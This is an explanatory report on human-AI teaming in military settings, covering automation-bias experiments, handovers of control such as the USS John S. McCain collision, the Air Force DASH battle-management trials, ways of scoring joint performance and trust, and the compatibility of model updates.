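*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in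 testing, and the researchers decided at random whether its advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those at the top. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

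The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more willing to follow it without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect. Some participants also changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so few people were at the top of the index.

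People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Practice at identifying aircraft without help may therefore protect operators as much as lessons about AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

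The result is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. Civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI. The cadets' total of 516 trials nearly equals the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's own correct answer, and a cadet who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

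Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An armed force that tells operators a detector is "fully tested" should also tell them the test conditions, or they may trust it in conditions where it wasn't tested, such as dust.

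People sometimes reject a correct output because the display makes it hard to read. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew rejecting correct output from their combat system. The system recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. Under extreme stress, they had to read its altitude as a number on a small screen and work out whether it was rising. An arrow pointing up might have been enough to show them that it was.

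### When to give advice, and how much

Designers can have operators give their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In a 1997 study of flight planning, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton found that an early computer suggestion influenced how airline dispatchers and pilots assessed the situation, and led some to accept a poor plan. Asking for a judgement first was among the methods that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment, but it also makes people more attached to their own answer.

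In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's reading of an X-ray from the start with showing it after they had recorded a provisional reading of their own. Those who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This can do harm when the AI is usually right. If 80 of 100 recommendations are correct and people become 10 percentage points less likely to accept any of them, they accept eight fewer correct recommendations and only two fewer wrong ones. The extra step did not lengthen the task, perhaps because the radiologists had to examine the X-ray anyway. An operator who would otherwise not have looked at the evidence would need more time.

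Showing several options gives people more to compare. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people label pictures using the AI's single best answer, a fixed number of top answers, or a conformal prediction set, which is a list that gets longer as the AI becomes less certain. On easy pictures, the sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They offered some advantage on pictures unlike the AI's training data, especially when the sets were small. This suggests showing one answer in ordinary conditions and a short list when the component is uncertain, such as "vegetation or person" for the soldier.

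The time needed to review a list of options depends on how long each one takes to check. If an officer needs 40 seconds to compare a route with the map, three routes take two minutes. That is acceptable the evening before a convoy leaves, but on the road the officer may have time to read only two words. Several options can also share a mistake. If a planner works out all three routes from a map that still shows a destroyed bridge as intact, choosing between them will not correct the error.

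Requiring a check before operators accept a recommendation may not prevent errors, because people can complete many checks without thinking. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions (errors of commission) and to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A second signature may therefore add little if both people look at the same recommendation.

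A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. A check should therefore require information that the person can get only from the evidence. Before seeing the system's description of a site, an analyst could enter the date of the image and mark the building's entrances, instead of ticking "I have reviewed the image". Marking the entrances would make a school gate harder to overlook.

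Such checks take a lot of time. If a system recommends 1,000 sites a day and each check takes ten minutes, the work takes 167 hours, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Five analysts could properly check only about a quarter of the list, and would have to rush to check all of it. The number of recommendations should depend on how many the analysts can check properly, though a commander under attack may have to accept more risk.

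### Passing control from a machine to a person

Sometimes a person has to take over a task from the system. The person needs advance notice and time to understand the situation. Both sides need confirmation that the transfer has happened, and everyone has to know who holds authority over each function.

An operator taking over from an automated vehicle needs much less time to press a button than to regain proper control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. At 15 kilometres an hour, a supply truck travels 108 metres in 26 seconds and 167 metres in 40.

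Few problems on a dirt road are visible that far ahead, so a truck should usually stop before it asks for help. The sequence could work like this:

1. The truck brakes to a halt, holds its brakes on and sends the operator a sound, a picture and a short reason.
2. The operator's screen shows the truck's present steering angle and speed, and the operator sets the manual controls to match.
3. The operator asks for control of steering and speed together. The truck accepts, and both the screen and a lamp on the truck show that a person is now driving.
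4. If nobody responds within 30 seconds, the truck stays where it is and alerts a second operator.
5. A soldier's stop control works throughout, whoever is driving. Only the operator can restart the truck, after checking with the soldier.

Setting the controls to match the truck's current motion matters because a lever may still be where someone last left it. If the lever is set to full speed when control passes, the truck will lurch forward. Engineers call a transfer without such a jolt "bumpless".

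Pilots in a two-seat cockpit confirm transfers of control aloud. The pilot giving up the controls announces the transfer, the other pilot acknowledges it, and the first pilot repeats the announcement. This takes a few seconds, so an emergency may require a faster way to take control, but any such shortcut also makes it easier to take control by accident.

### The USS *John S. McCain* collision

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The steering worked the whole time, but the crew lost track of who was steering. No learned component was involved, and the ship's computerised controls only relayed people's steering and engine commands.

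According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the events leading to the collision began at 5:19 a.m., when the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. The captain ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles at the next console. While making that change, the crew mistakenly moved the steering to that console too. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

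The mistake was possible because the steering was in a backup manual mode. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, so one console could take the steering without the other's agreement. Paradies (2017) quotes the Navy's report, which describes an "offer of control" that existed at every other station while the ship was in this mode.

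Two more errors of the same kind followed:

- The transfer had separated the controls for the left and right propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* gives the speeds as 44 and 87 revolutions a minute, a difference that turned the ship further left, towards the tanker.
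- Sailors at a third steering position, in the stern, then took control to help. Their console was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left as soon as control passed to them.

The bridge had a large red button that would have returned steering to the main console. Nobody pressed it, because the crew believed it sent control to the stern. In findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the investigators concluded that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision. Less than four minutes passed between the accidental transfer and the impact.

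The investigators mainly blamed the Navy's oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console, and the people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. But the investigators also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the errors more likely. Either a better screen or a rested, well-trained crew might alone have prevented the accident.

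The NTSB recommended that ships with this system use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that this was probably crews' most common request, and that the Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020. Rear Adm. Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, called the touchscreen design "overly complex".

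Everyone nearby can see the position of a physical lever, which might have revealed the mismatched propellers. But a lever alone would not have stopped the steering from moving to another console. Preventing that required a transfer that both stations had to confirm, and a plain display at each station of who controlled what. Rear Adm. Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, also wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen, so that sailors would not have to hunt for it. This would help sailors on loan from other ships of the same class, but not someone who, like the lee helmsman, had trained on a different class.

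### Taking over when two sensors disagree

An autonomous vehicle often starts the transfer of control itself, so it has to detect when it needs an operator's help. The truck detector would never have triggered a request for help with the kneeling soldier, because it classified him as a bush with high confidence. In some cases like this, a disagreement between two sensors can trigger a request, but the operator then has to decide which sensor to believe.

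Andersson and Othman (2026) tested this with 33 people in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Participants watched simulated video from a driverless ground vehicle on a supply run and from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. The vehicle stopped at a narrow passage and prompted the participant to either let it continue by itself or take over. In the rounds they analysed, the vehicle's camera always showed a clear path. The drone's earlier video also showed a clear path in half of these rounds, and showed a truck or fallen logs in the way in the other half.

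Participants took over in 31.8 per cent of the rounds with conflicting pictures and 7.6 per cent of the others. None of these interventions was necessary, since the path was always clear. But they were not unreasonable, because taking over carried no penalty. The round ended as soon as participants made their choice, so nobody had to drive. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how conflicting information affects the decision to take over, but not of how well people drive afterwards.

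The conflict did not significantly lengthen decisions, which took 3.6 seconds on average across both conditions. Participants may have decided this quickly because the vehicle had already stopped and they had seen the drone's picture before the request arrived.

Several participants did not know how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. The drone's picture and the vehicle's may both be correct if somebody moved the truck between the two. Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference between the pictures. For the supply trucks, a label such as "drone picture, 10 seconds old" would take up little space. A new picture would be better still if the drone could turn back.

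The experiment also compared this arrangement with one in which the vehicle made every decision and participants could only watch. Participants felt more responsible when they had to answer requests, scoring 3.9 out of 7 against 2.9, and reported about the same mental workload. But every short video ended with a request, so they never faced the hours of inactivity that make real supervision difficult. They also rated the system as less reliable when it asked for help, even though its information was no worse. Designers should not suppress requests because of this, but operators may need to learn in training that a request can mean the system is working properly.

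### Controlling a drone from a fighter cockpit

A fighter pilot who directs a drone has to supervise it while doing a job that already demands full attention. On 21 October 2025, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, over a test range in Nevada. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, worked on the flight with Lockheed Martin and L3Harris, which supplied the data links and radios. General Atomics described the flight as part of a series of demonstrations it funded itself.

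The flight is good evidence that a pilot can send commands from an F-22 to another company's drone. A Lockheed Martin executive called the cockpit interface "simple and intuitive". That may be true, but the companies' announcements, as Defense One reports them, include no figures for the pilot's workload, the time spent looking at the tablet or the effect on the pilot's own flying. General Atomics was competing for Air Force contracts at the time, so it had a strong incentive to choose conditions in which the flight would succeed.

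In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for estimating how many robots one person can control. It uses the time each instruction takes and the time the robot can then work without attention.

Number of robots = (time without attention + time per instruction) ÷ time per instruction

Suppose a pilot takes 8 seconds to give a drone an instruction, and the drone can then fly alone for 60 seconds. The formula gives 8.5 drones for a pilot who does nothing else. A pilot who can spare only 20 per cent of their attention could manage 1.7, which in practice means one. If a fight requires a new instruction after every 20 seconds of independent flight, the number falls to 0.7, and the pilot cannot properly control even one drone.

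The formula treats attention as neatly divisible, so it is probably too optimistic. Looking up from a tablet and working out what has changed also takes time. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each get 4.8 kilometres closer during one 8-second instruction.

To test whether the interface works, the Air Force would need to have pilots fly the same demanding mission with and without a drone. It could compare how long they look down, how late they notice threats and how many mistakes they make flying their own aircraft. Some flights with the drone should include a lost link or unexpected behavior, because a drone that follows every instruction correctly is the easiest for the pilot to manage.

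## Measuring how people and the component perform together

A test of joint performance needs to score people alone, the component alone, and both together on the same cases. If the Air Force only compared pilots flying the same mission with and without a drone, it would learn whether the drone helps the pilot, but not whether the pilot improves on what the drone's software would do alone.

### Designing the test

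In this invented example, an army has a learned classifier that labels vehicles in drone pictures as military or civilian, and an analyst accepts or changes each label. Testers collect 200 pictures whose correct labels they know. They can score the classifier alone by running it on all 200. Scoring people is harder, because an analyst who has already judged a picture may remember it. The testers therefore split the pictures into two sets of 100, A and B, and the analysts into four groups.

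| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, alone | Set B, with the classifier |
| 2 | Set B, alone | Set A, with the classifier |
| 3 | Set A, with the classifier | Set B, alone |
| 4 | Set B, with the classifier | Set A, alone |

Between them, the groups judge every picture both with and without the classifier, and neither way of working benefits from always coming second.

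The analysts should be the kind of people who would do the job in the field, with the same training and the same time per picture. Published experiments often don't meet this standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Twenty of them used novices, and seven used simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers choose when the advice is wrong, but a real classifier may tend to fail on pictures that would also mislead a person, such as a farm truck under a camouflage net. A test with randomly placed errors could therefore make the analysts look better at catching mistakes than they would be in the field.

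Testers also have to decide what to measure. For the drone pictures, the share of correct answers may be enough. For the supply trucks, it would be better to have soldiers walk alongside and to measure how close the trucks come to people and how long the journey takes, because an operator and a detector could label most objects correctly even if the soldiers were halting a truck every few minutes.

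### Finding where the team loses cases

Suppose the test gives these results.

| | Correct out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 160 | 80% |
| Classifier alone | 176 | 88% |
| Analysts with the classifier | 170 | 85% |

A supplier could truthfully report that the classifier raised the analysts' accuracy by five percentage points, even though the army would have got six more pictures right by accepting every label the classifier gave. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies compare the joint result only with that of people working alone, a comparison that would not show this shortfall.

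Two reliance rates explain why the analysts labelled six fewer pictures correctly than the classifier did alone. They accepted 165 of the classifier's 176 correct labels (94 per cent) and corrected 5 of its 24 wrong ones (21 per cent). They therefore lost 11 pictures by rejecting correct labels and gained 5 by fixing wrong ones. With the same 11 mistaken rejections, they would have had to correct at least 12 of the 24 wrong labels to beat the classifier.

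The rates do not show whether the analysts could have recognised the wrong labels. To find out, testers can ask each analyst for an answer before showing the label.

| Analyst's first answer | Classifier's label | Pictures | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 145 | 145 |
| Wrong | Right | 31 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 0 |

The analysts, the classifier or both were right about 191 pictures, so a team that always knew which to believe would have scored 191. This team got 21 of those pictures wrong. In 11 cases the analysts kept a wrong answer when the classifier was right, and in 10 they gave up a right answer because the classifier disagreed.

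*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the advice, out of those where they were wrong and the advice was right. Here it is 20 ÷ 31, or 65 per cent.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their answer, out of those where they were right and the advice was wrong. Here it is 5 ÷ 15, or 33 per cent.

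The analysts therefore switched to the classifier's label 65 per cent of the time when it was right and 67 per cent of the time when it was wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second, which gives 0.97 here. A ratio of 1 would mean people followed good and bad advice equally often.

The analysts accepted 94 per cent of correct labels and only 79 per cent of wrong ones. The difference arises because they already agreed with most of the correct labels, so it is not evidence of good judgement. When they disagreed with the classifier, they could not tell which of them was right. Designers who urge analysts to trust the classifier more could at best raise the score to the classifier's 176. To do better, the analysts need evidence that separates its correct labels from its wrong ones, such as a second picture from another angle.

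Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice can change how they use it, as happened in the experiment with veterinary radiologists. If the fielded system will show its label immediately, the joint score should come from a test that also shows the label immediately. A separate group can give first answers.

### Including enough errors

The test used 200 pictures, but its results depend on far fewer. There were only 16 pictures where either the analysts' final answer or the classifier's was right and the other was wrong, and the classifier was right on 11 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The 21 per cent correction rate is based on 24 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 40 per cent. Adding more analysts would only partly reduce this uncertainty, because they would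 all be looking at the same errors.

The fewer errors a component makes, the harder it is to measure how operators respond to them. The truck detector mislabels about one object in 100, so testers would need about 10,000 objects to see 100 errors. They could add errors to a shorter test, but operators who see an error every few minutes will become more watchful than they would be after months of correct labels. One compromise is a long run of ordinary cases followed by a final session with many errors, held in conditions such as dust.

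Testers can then combine the two reliance rates with the error rate they expect in the field. If the truck operator had the analysts' rates and reviewed 10,000 labels, the operator would reject about 619 of the 9,900 correct ones and fix about 21 of the 100 wrong ones. The team would get 9,302 right, while the detector alone would get 9,900.

The operator makes about 30 needless rejections for every error he or she catches. If each rejection slows a truck for 48 seconds and some of the errors involve people in its path, the operator's check is probably worthwhile. If the task is to sort pictures for an archive, the army should let the classifier work alone and check a sample of its results.

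### What pooled experiments have found

The pattern in the example is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

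| Joint result compared with the better of people and AI | g |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, pictures or other content | +0.19 |
| Tasks where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks where people were better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks probably is not.

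In one set of experiments in the review, people working with an AI did better than either alone only when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In both tasks, people used the same kind of display and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. In identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. That seems likely, and people who do barely better than guessing also have little to add.

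Combinations of people and a component did worst when the component alone made the decision better than people did. This is a problem for armed forces, which often want a component for that reason. Giving people and the component the parts of the work that each does better might help more than having a person check every output. But only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

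Some of the shortfall may also come from the method. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores in a given experiment is probably partly luck, and the joint result is compared with that score.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates of this shortfall overlap, so this is not good evidence that it has grown. Strikingly, though, it has persisted with newer AI and an almost entirely different set of studies.

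Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The other 91 per cent may show that people did better with the AI than without it, but they cannot show whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone.

The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in the 2024 review they made no significant difference to joint performance. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that used explanations may also have differed in other ways.

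AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and an AI auditor from a different company found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. The main figures are probably sound, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the update includes only peer-reviewed experiments and peer review takes time. A stronger model raises the score the team has to beat, so the shortfall could widen unless people also get better at spotting the model's remaining errors.

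### Speed in the first two DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a military software team have a week or two to build tools for battle managers, who then try them in simulated combat.

DASH-1 came closest to a proper comparison of people with and without software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then used the new tools on similar but not identical ones. With the tools, they took a seventh as long to decide on average, and the tools made errors about as often as people did.

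Everyone used the tools second, so practice or an easier scenario may account for some of the improvement. Practice alone is unlikely to have made people seven times faster, but the four-group design would have removed the doubt.

The figure from DASH-2, in September 2025, was much larger. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI tools generated ten plans for attacking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

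Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who described the results, added that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor would work in certain weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements could be true, since the human plans may also have had errors, but neither Claude nor Henley gave error rates for both the software and the people.

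The two accounts also describe the task differently. In Henley's version, the tools chose the best available weapon system for each target, which is a smaller task than writing a whole attack plan. Anyone who quotes the 400-fold figure should know which of these tasks took the staff 16 minutes.

The sevenfold figure from DASH-1 is for people working with software, whereas the eight seconds in DASH-2 is only the time the software took to produce its plans. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each plan. Ten plans then take ten minutes and eight seconds, or about 61 seconds each. Staff took 320 seconds to write a plan, so including the checks reduces the speed advantage from 400-fold to about fivefold.

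Checking is a much bigger problem when there are large numbers of options. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Henley does not link this case to either company.

If 70 per cent of 6,000 options are valid, 1,800 are invalid. Nobody knows in advance which ones, so people have to check all 6,000. At one minute each, checking one hour of the machine's output takes 100 person-hours. Raising validity to 90 per cent would cut the invalid options to 600, but the checking would still take 100 person-hours.

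Checking would not catch every unsound option either. If officers spot 80 per cent of the unsound options and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the sound ones, they approve 3,990 sound options and 360 unsound ones, so about one approved option in 12 is still unsound.

A commander doesn't need 300 options for each problem, so the tool could rank its options and an officer could check only the top three. At one minute per option, checking them for 20 problems takes one hour. If 30 per cent of options are unsound and errors are independent, all three will be unsound for only 2.7 per cent of problems (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the three may share a mistake, so the officer should ask for options that depend on different sensors, routes or weapons. A useful test would record the time from receiving a problem to approving a sound plan and count the unsound plans that people approved.

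### Scores for people and machines in DASH-3

In DASH-3, held in autumn 2025, tools from six companies and a military team generated courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

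The large gap is good evidence that software can do this task well when it has clean data, but the conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explained that the problems deliberately went beyond the operators' normal training. They also worked under time pressure with unfamiliar, unclassified data. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

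People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents. The company that scored 97 per cent had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed, so the comparison should include the time it takes.

The figure is also the score of the best of several tools, so luck may have raised it. If seven tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and each made 40 plans, the highest scorer would typically reach about 92 per cent by luck alone. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but a buyer should test the winner again on new problems before relying on its score.

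Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports the other tools' scores, the number of plans behind each percentage, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* adds that the operators included both junior and senior people but gives no separate results for them, so it is unclear whether the senior operators also scored about 48 per cent.

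The most important missing figure is the score for people using the tool. The Air Force intends people to make the final decisions, so neither the 97 nor the 48 per cent score measures the arrangement it plans to use. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If officers improve such plans, the joint score could exceed 97 per cent. If they reject sound plans because the problem is unfamiliar, the score could be much lower. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

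### Results from MASH

When tools are linked in one workflow, as three companies' tools were in the 2026 MASH experiment, testers need to score the whole chain as well as each tool. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, the final output is right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The most specific result comes from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). He said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. By then the team had a week's practice. The developers also sat directly behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. The experiment's leader at the Air Force Research Laboratory saw more and better plans in the second week.

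This is a good way to improve a tool quickly, but it gives poor evidence of how much the tool will help a crew that took no part in its design and has no developers on hand. According to DefenseScoop, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way and offered only initial trends.

A later DASH experiment, in 2026, compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools, and software measured each run as it happened. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the experiment's leader saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for workload, speed or errors. The Air Force may well have collected data for a much better comparison than it has published.

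### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Operators who report the same level of trust in a system can perform very differently, although asking them for a rating is much easier than recording hundreds of decisions with known answers. Suppose the drone-picture classifier gets 24 of 200 labels wrong, and two analysts each rate their trust in it as 4 out of 5 and accept 150 of the labels. One rejects all 24 wrong labels and 26 correct ones. The other rejects 50 labels at random, and so typically catches only 6 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 18.

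Trust can also stay the same while performance changes. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. An aid then gave its answer, and they could change theirs. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 rounds for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

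The 80 participants included in the analysis rated their trust every ten rounds, and the ratings showed no significant change in either group. But people's final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, and one group came to switch to the aid's answer more often while the other did so less often. Someone who used only questionnaires to monitor the group whose aid became less reliable would have missed the decline. The participants were online workers doing a simple task without feedback, so the size of the effect may not carry over to military operators.

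A more realistic study found a closer link between trust and the quality of the advice. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed how likely each radar signal was to be a real target, and the researchers deliberately included misleading scores. Each person flew four missions, in an order that varied between people.

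During the missions, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 in missions with mostly good advice and 2.4 in missions with mostly bad advice. But these ratings were not significantly related to how accurately people identified targets or how often they followed the advice. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission were significantly related to both, with correlations of 0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for following advice. They accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 23 per cent of the variation in following advice.

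Even that link between trust and accuracy may be weak evidence of the participants' judgement. Good advice makes people trust a system more and also helps them find the right targets, so trust and accuracy can rise together even if people follow every recommendation. The simulator also told participants after each decision whether they had been right, which real operators often do not learn.

Some studies find a stronger connection between trust and reliance. In the second ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the correlation between trust and following the aid was 0.67 without confidence figures and 0.59 with them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), however, describes interviews in which students reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and high trust in human experts but low reliance on them.

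Questionnaires still have a use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) cites a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system, so a commander could treat a sudden drop in scores as a warning that crews are about to stop using the system. The scores would not show whether the crews were right to stop.

A better question has an answer that testers can check. *Knowing About Knowing* describes asking people how many decisions they got right and subtracting the true number. Testers could similarly ask operators how many of the component's next 100 labels will be wrong in clear air and how many in dust, then subtract the actual numbers. An operator who answers "one" for both has a mental model that is about right in clear air but badly wrong in dust, where the truck detector makes ten or eleven errors in 100.

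## Updating the component without surprising those who rely on it

An operator learns how one version of the detector behaves. If the company releases a retrained version overnight, that knowledge may no longer be correct, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

### How a more accurate model can lower joint performance

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects and gets 900 right. The 100 it gets wrong are the ones closest to the ground. The operator has learned this pattern, checks every low object and leaves the rest to the detector, so together they get all 1,000 right.

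The company then retrains the detector, and the new version gets 930 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right (900) | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong (100) | 90 | 10 |

The operator still checks the low objects and fixes the ten errors that remain there, but accepts the 60 new errors, which are all on taller objects. Although the detector now labels 30 more objects correctly, the team ends up with 60 fewer correct labels than before the update.

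The loss comes from the operator's knowledge of the old version. An operator who knew no pattern and checked 100 objects at random would have got about 937 right after the update, up from 910.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have learned. They tested it with the kind of production-line game they had used to study error boundaries. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the work, describes 150 rounds in which the AI adviser's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through. Teams did better after the update if it kept to the error pattern people had learned, but worse if it introduced errors outside that pattern, even though the adviser was more accurate. Performance dropped after the change and then settled as people learned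 the new pattern.

Truck operators get much less feedback than players of that game, so recovery on the road could take much longer.

### Measuring compatibility

The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

Compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right = 840 ÷ 900 = 93%

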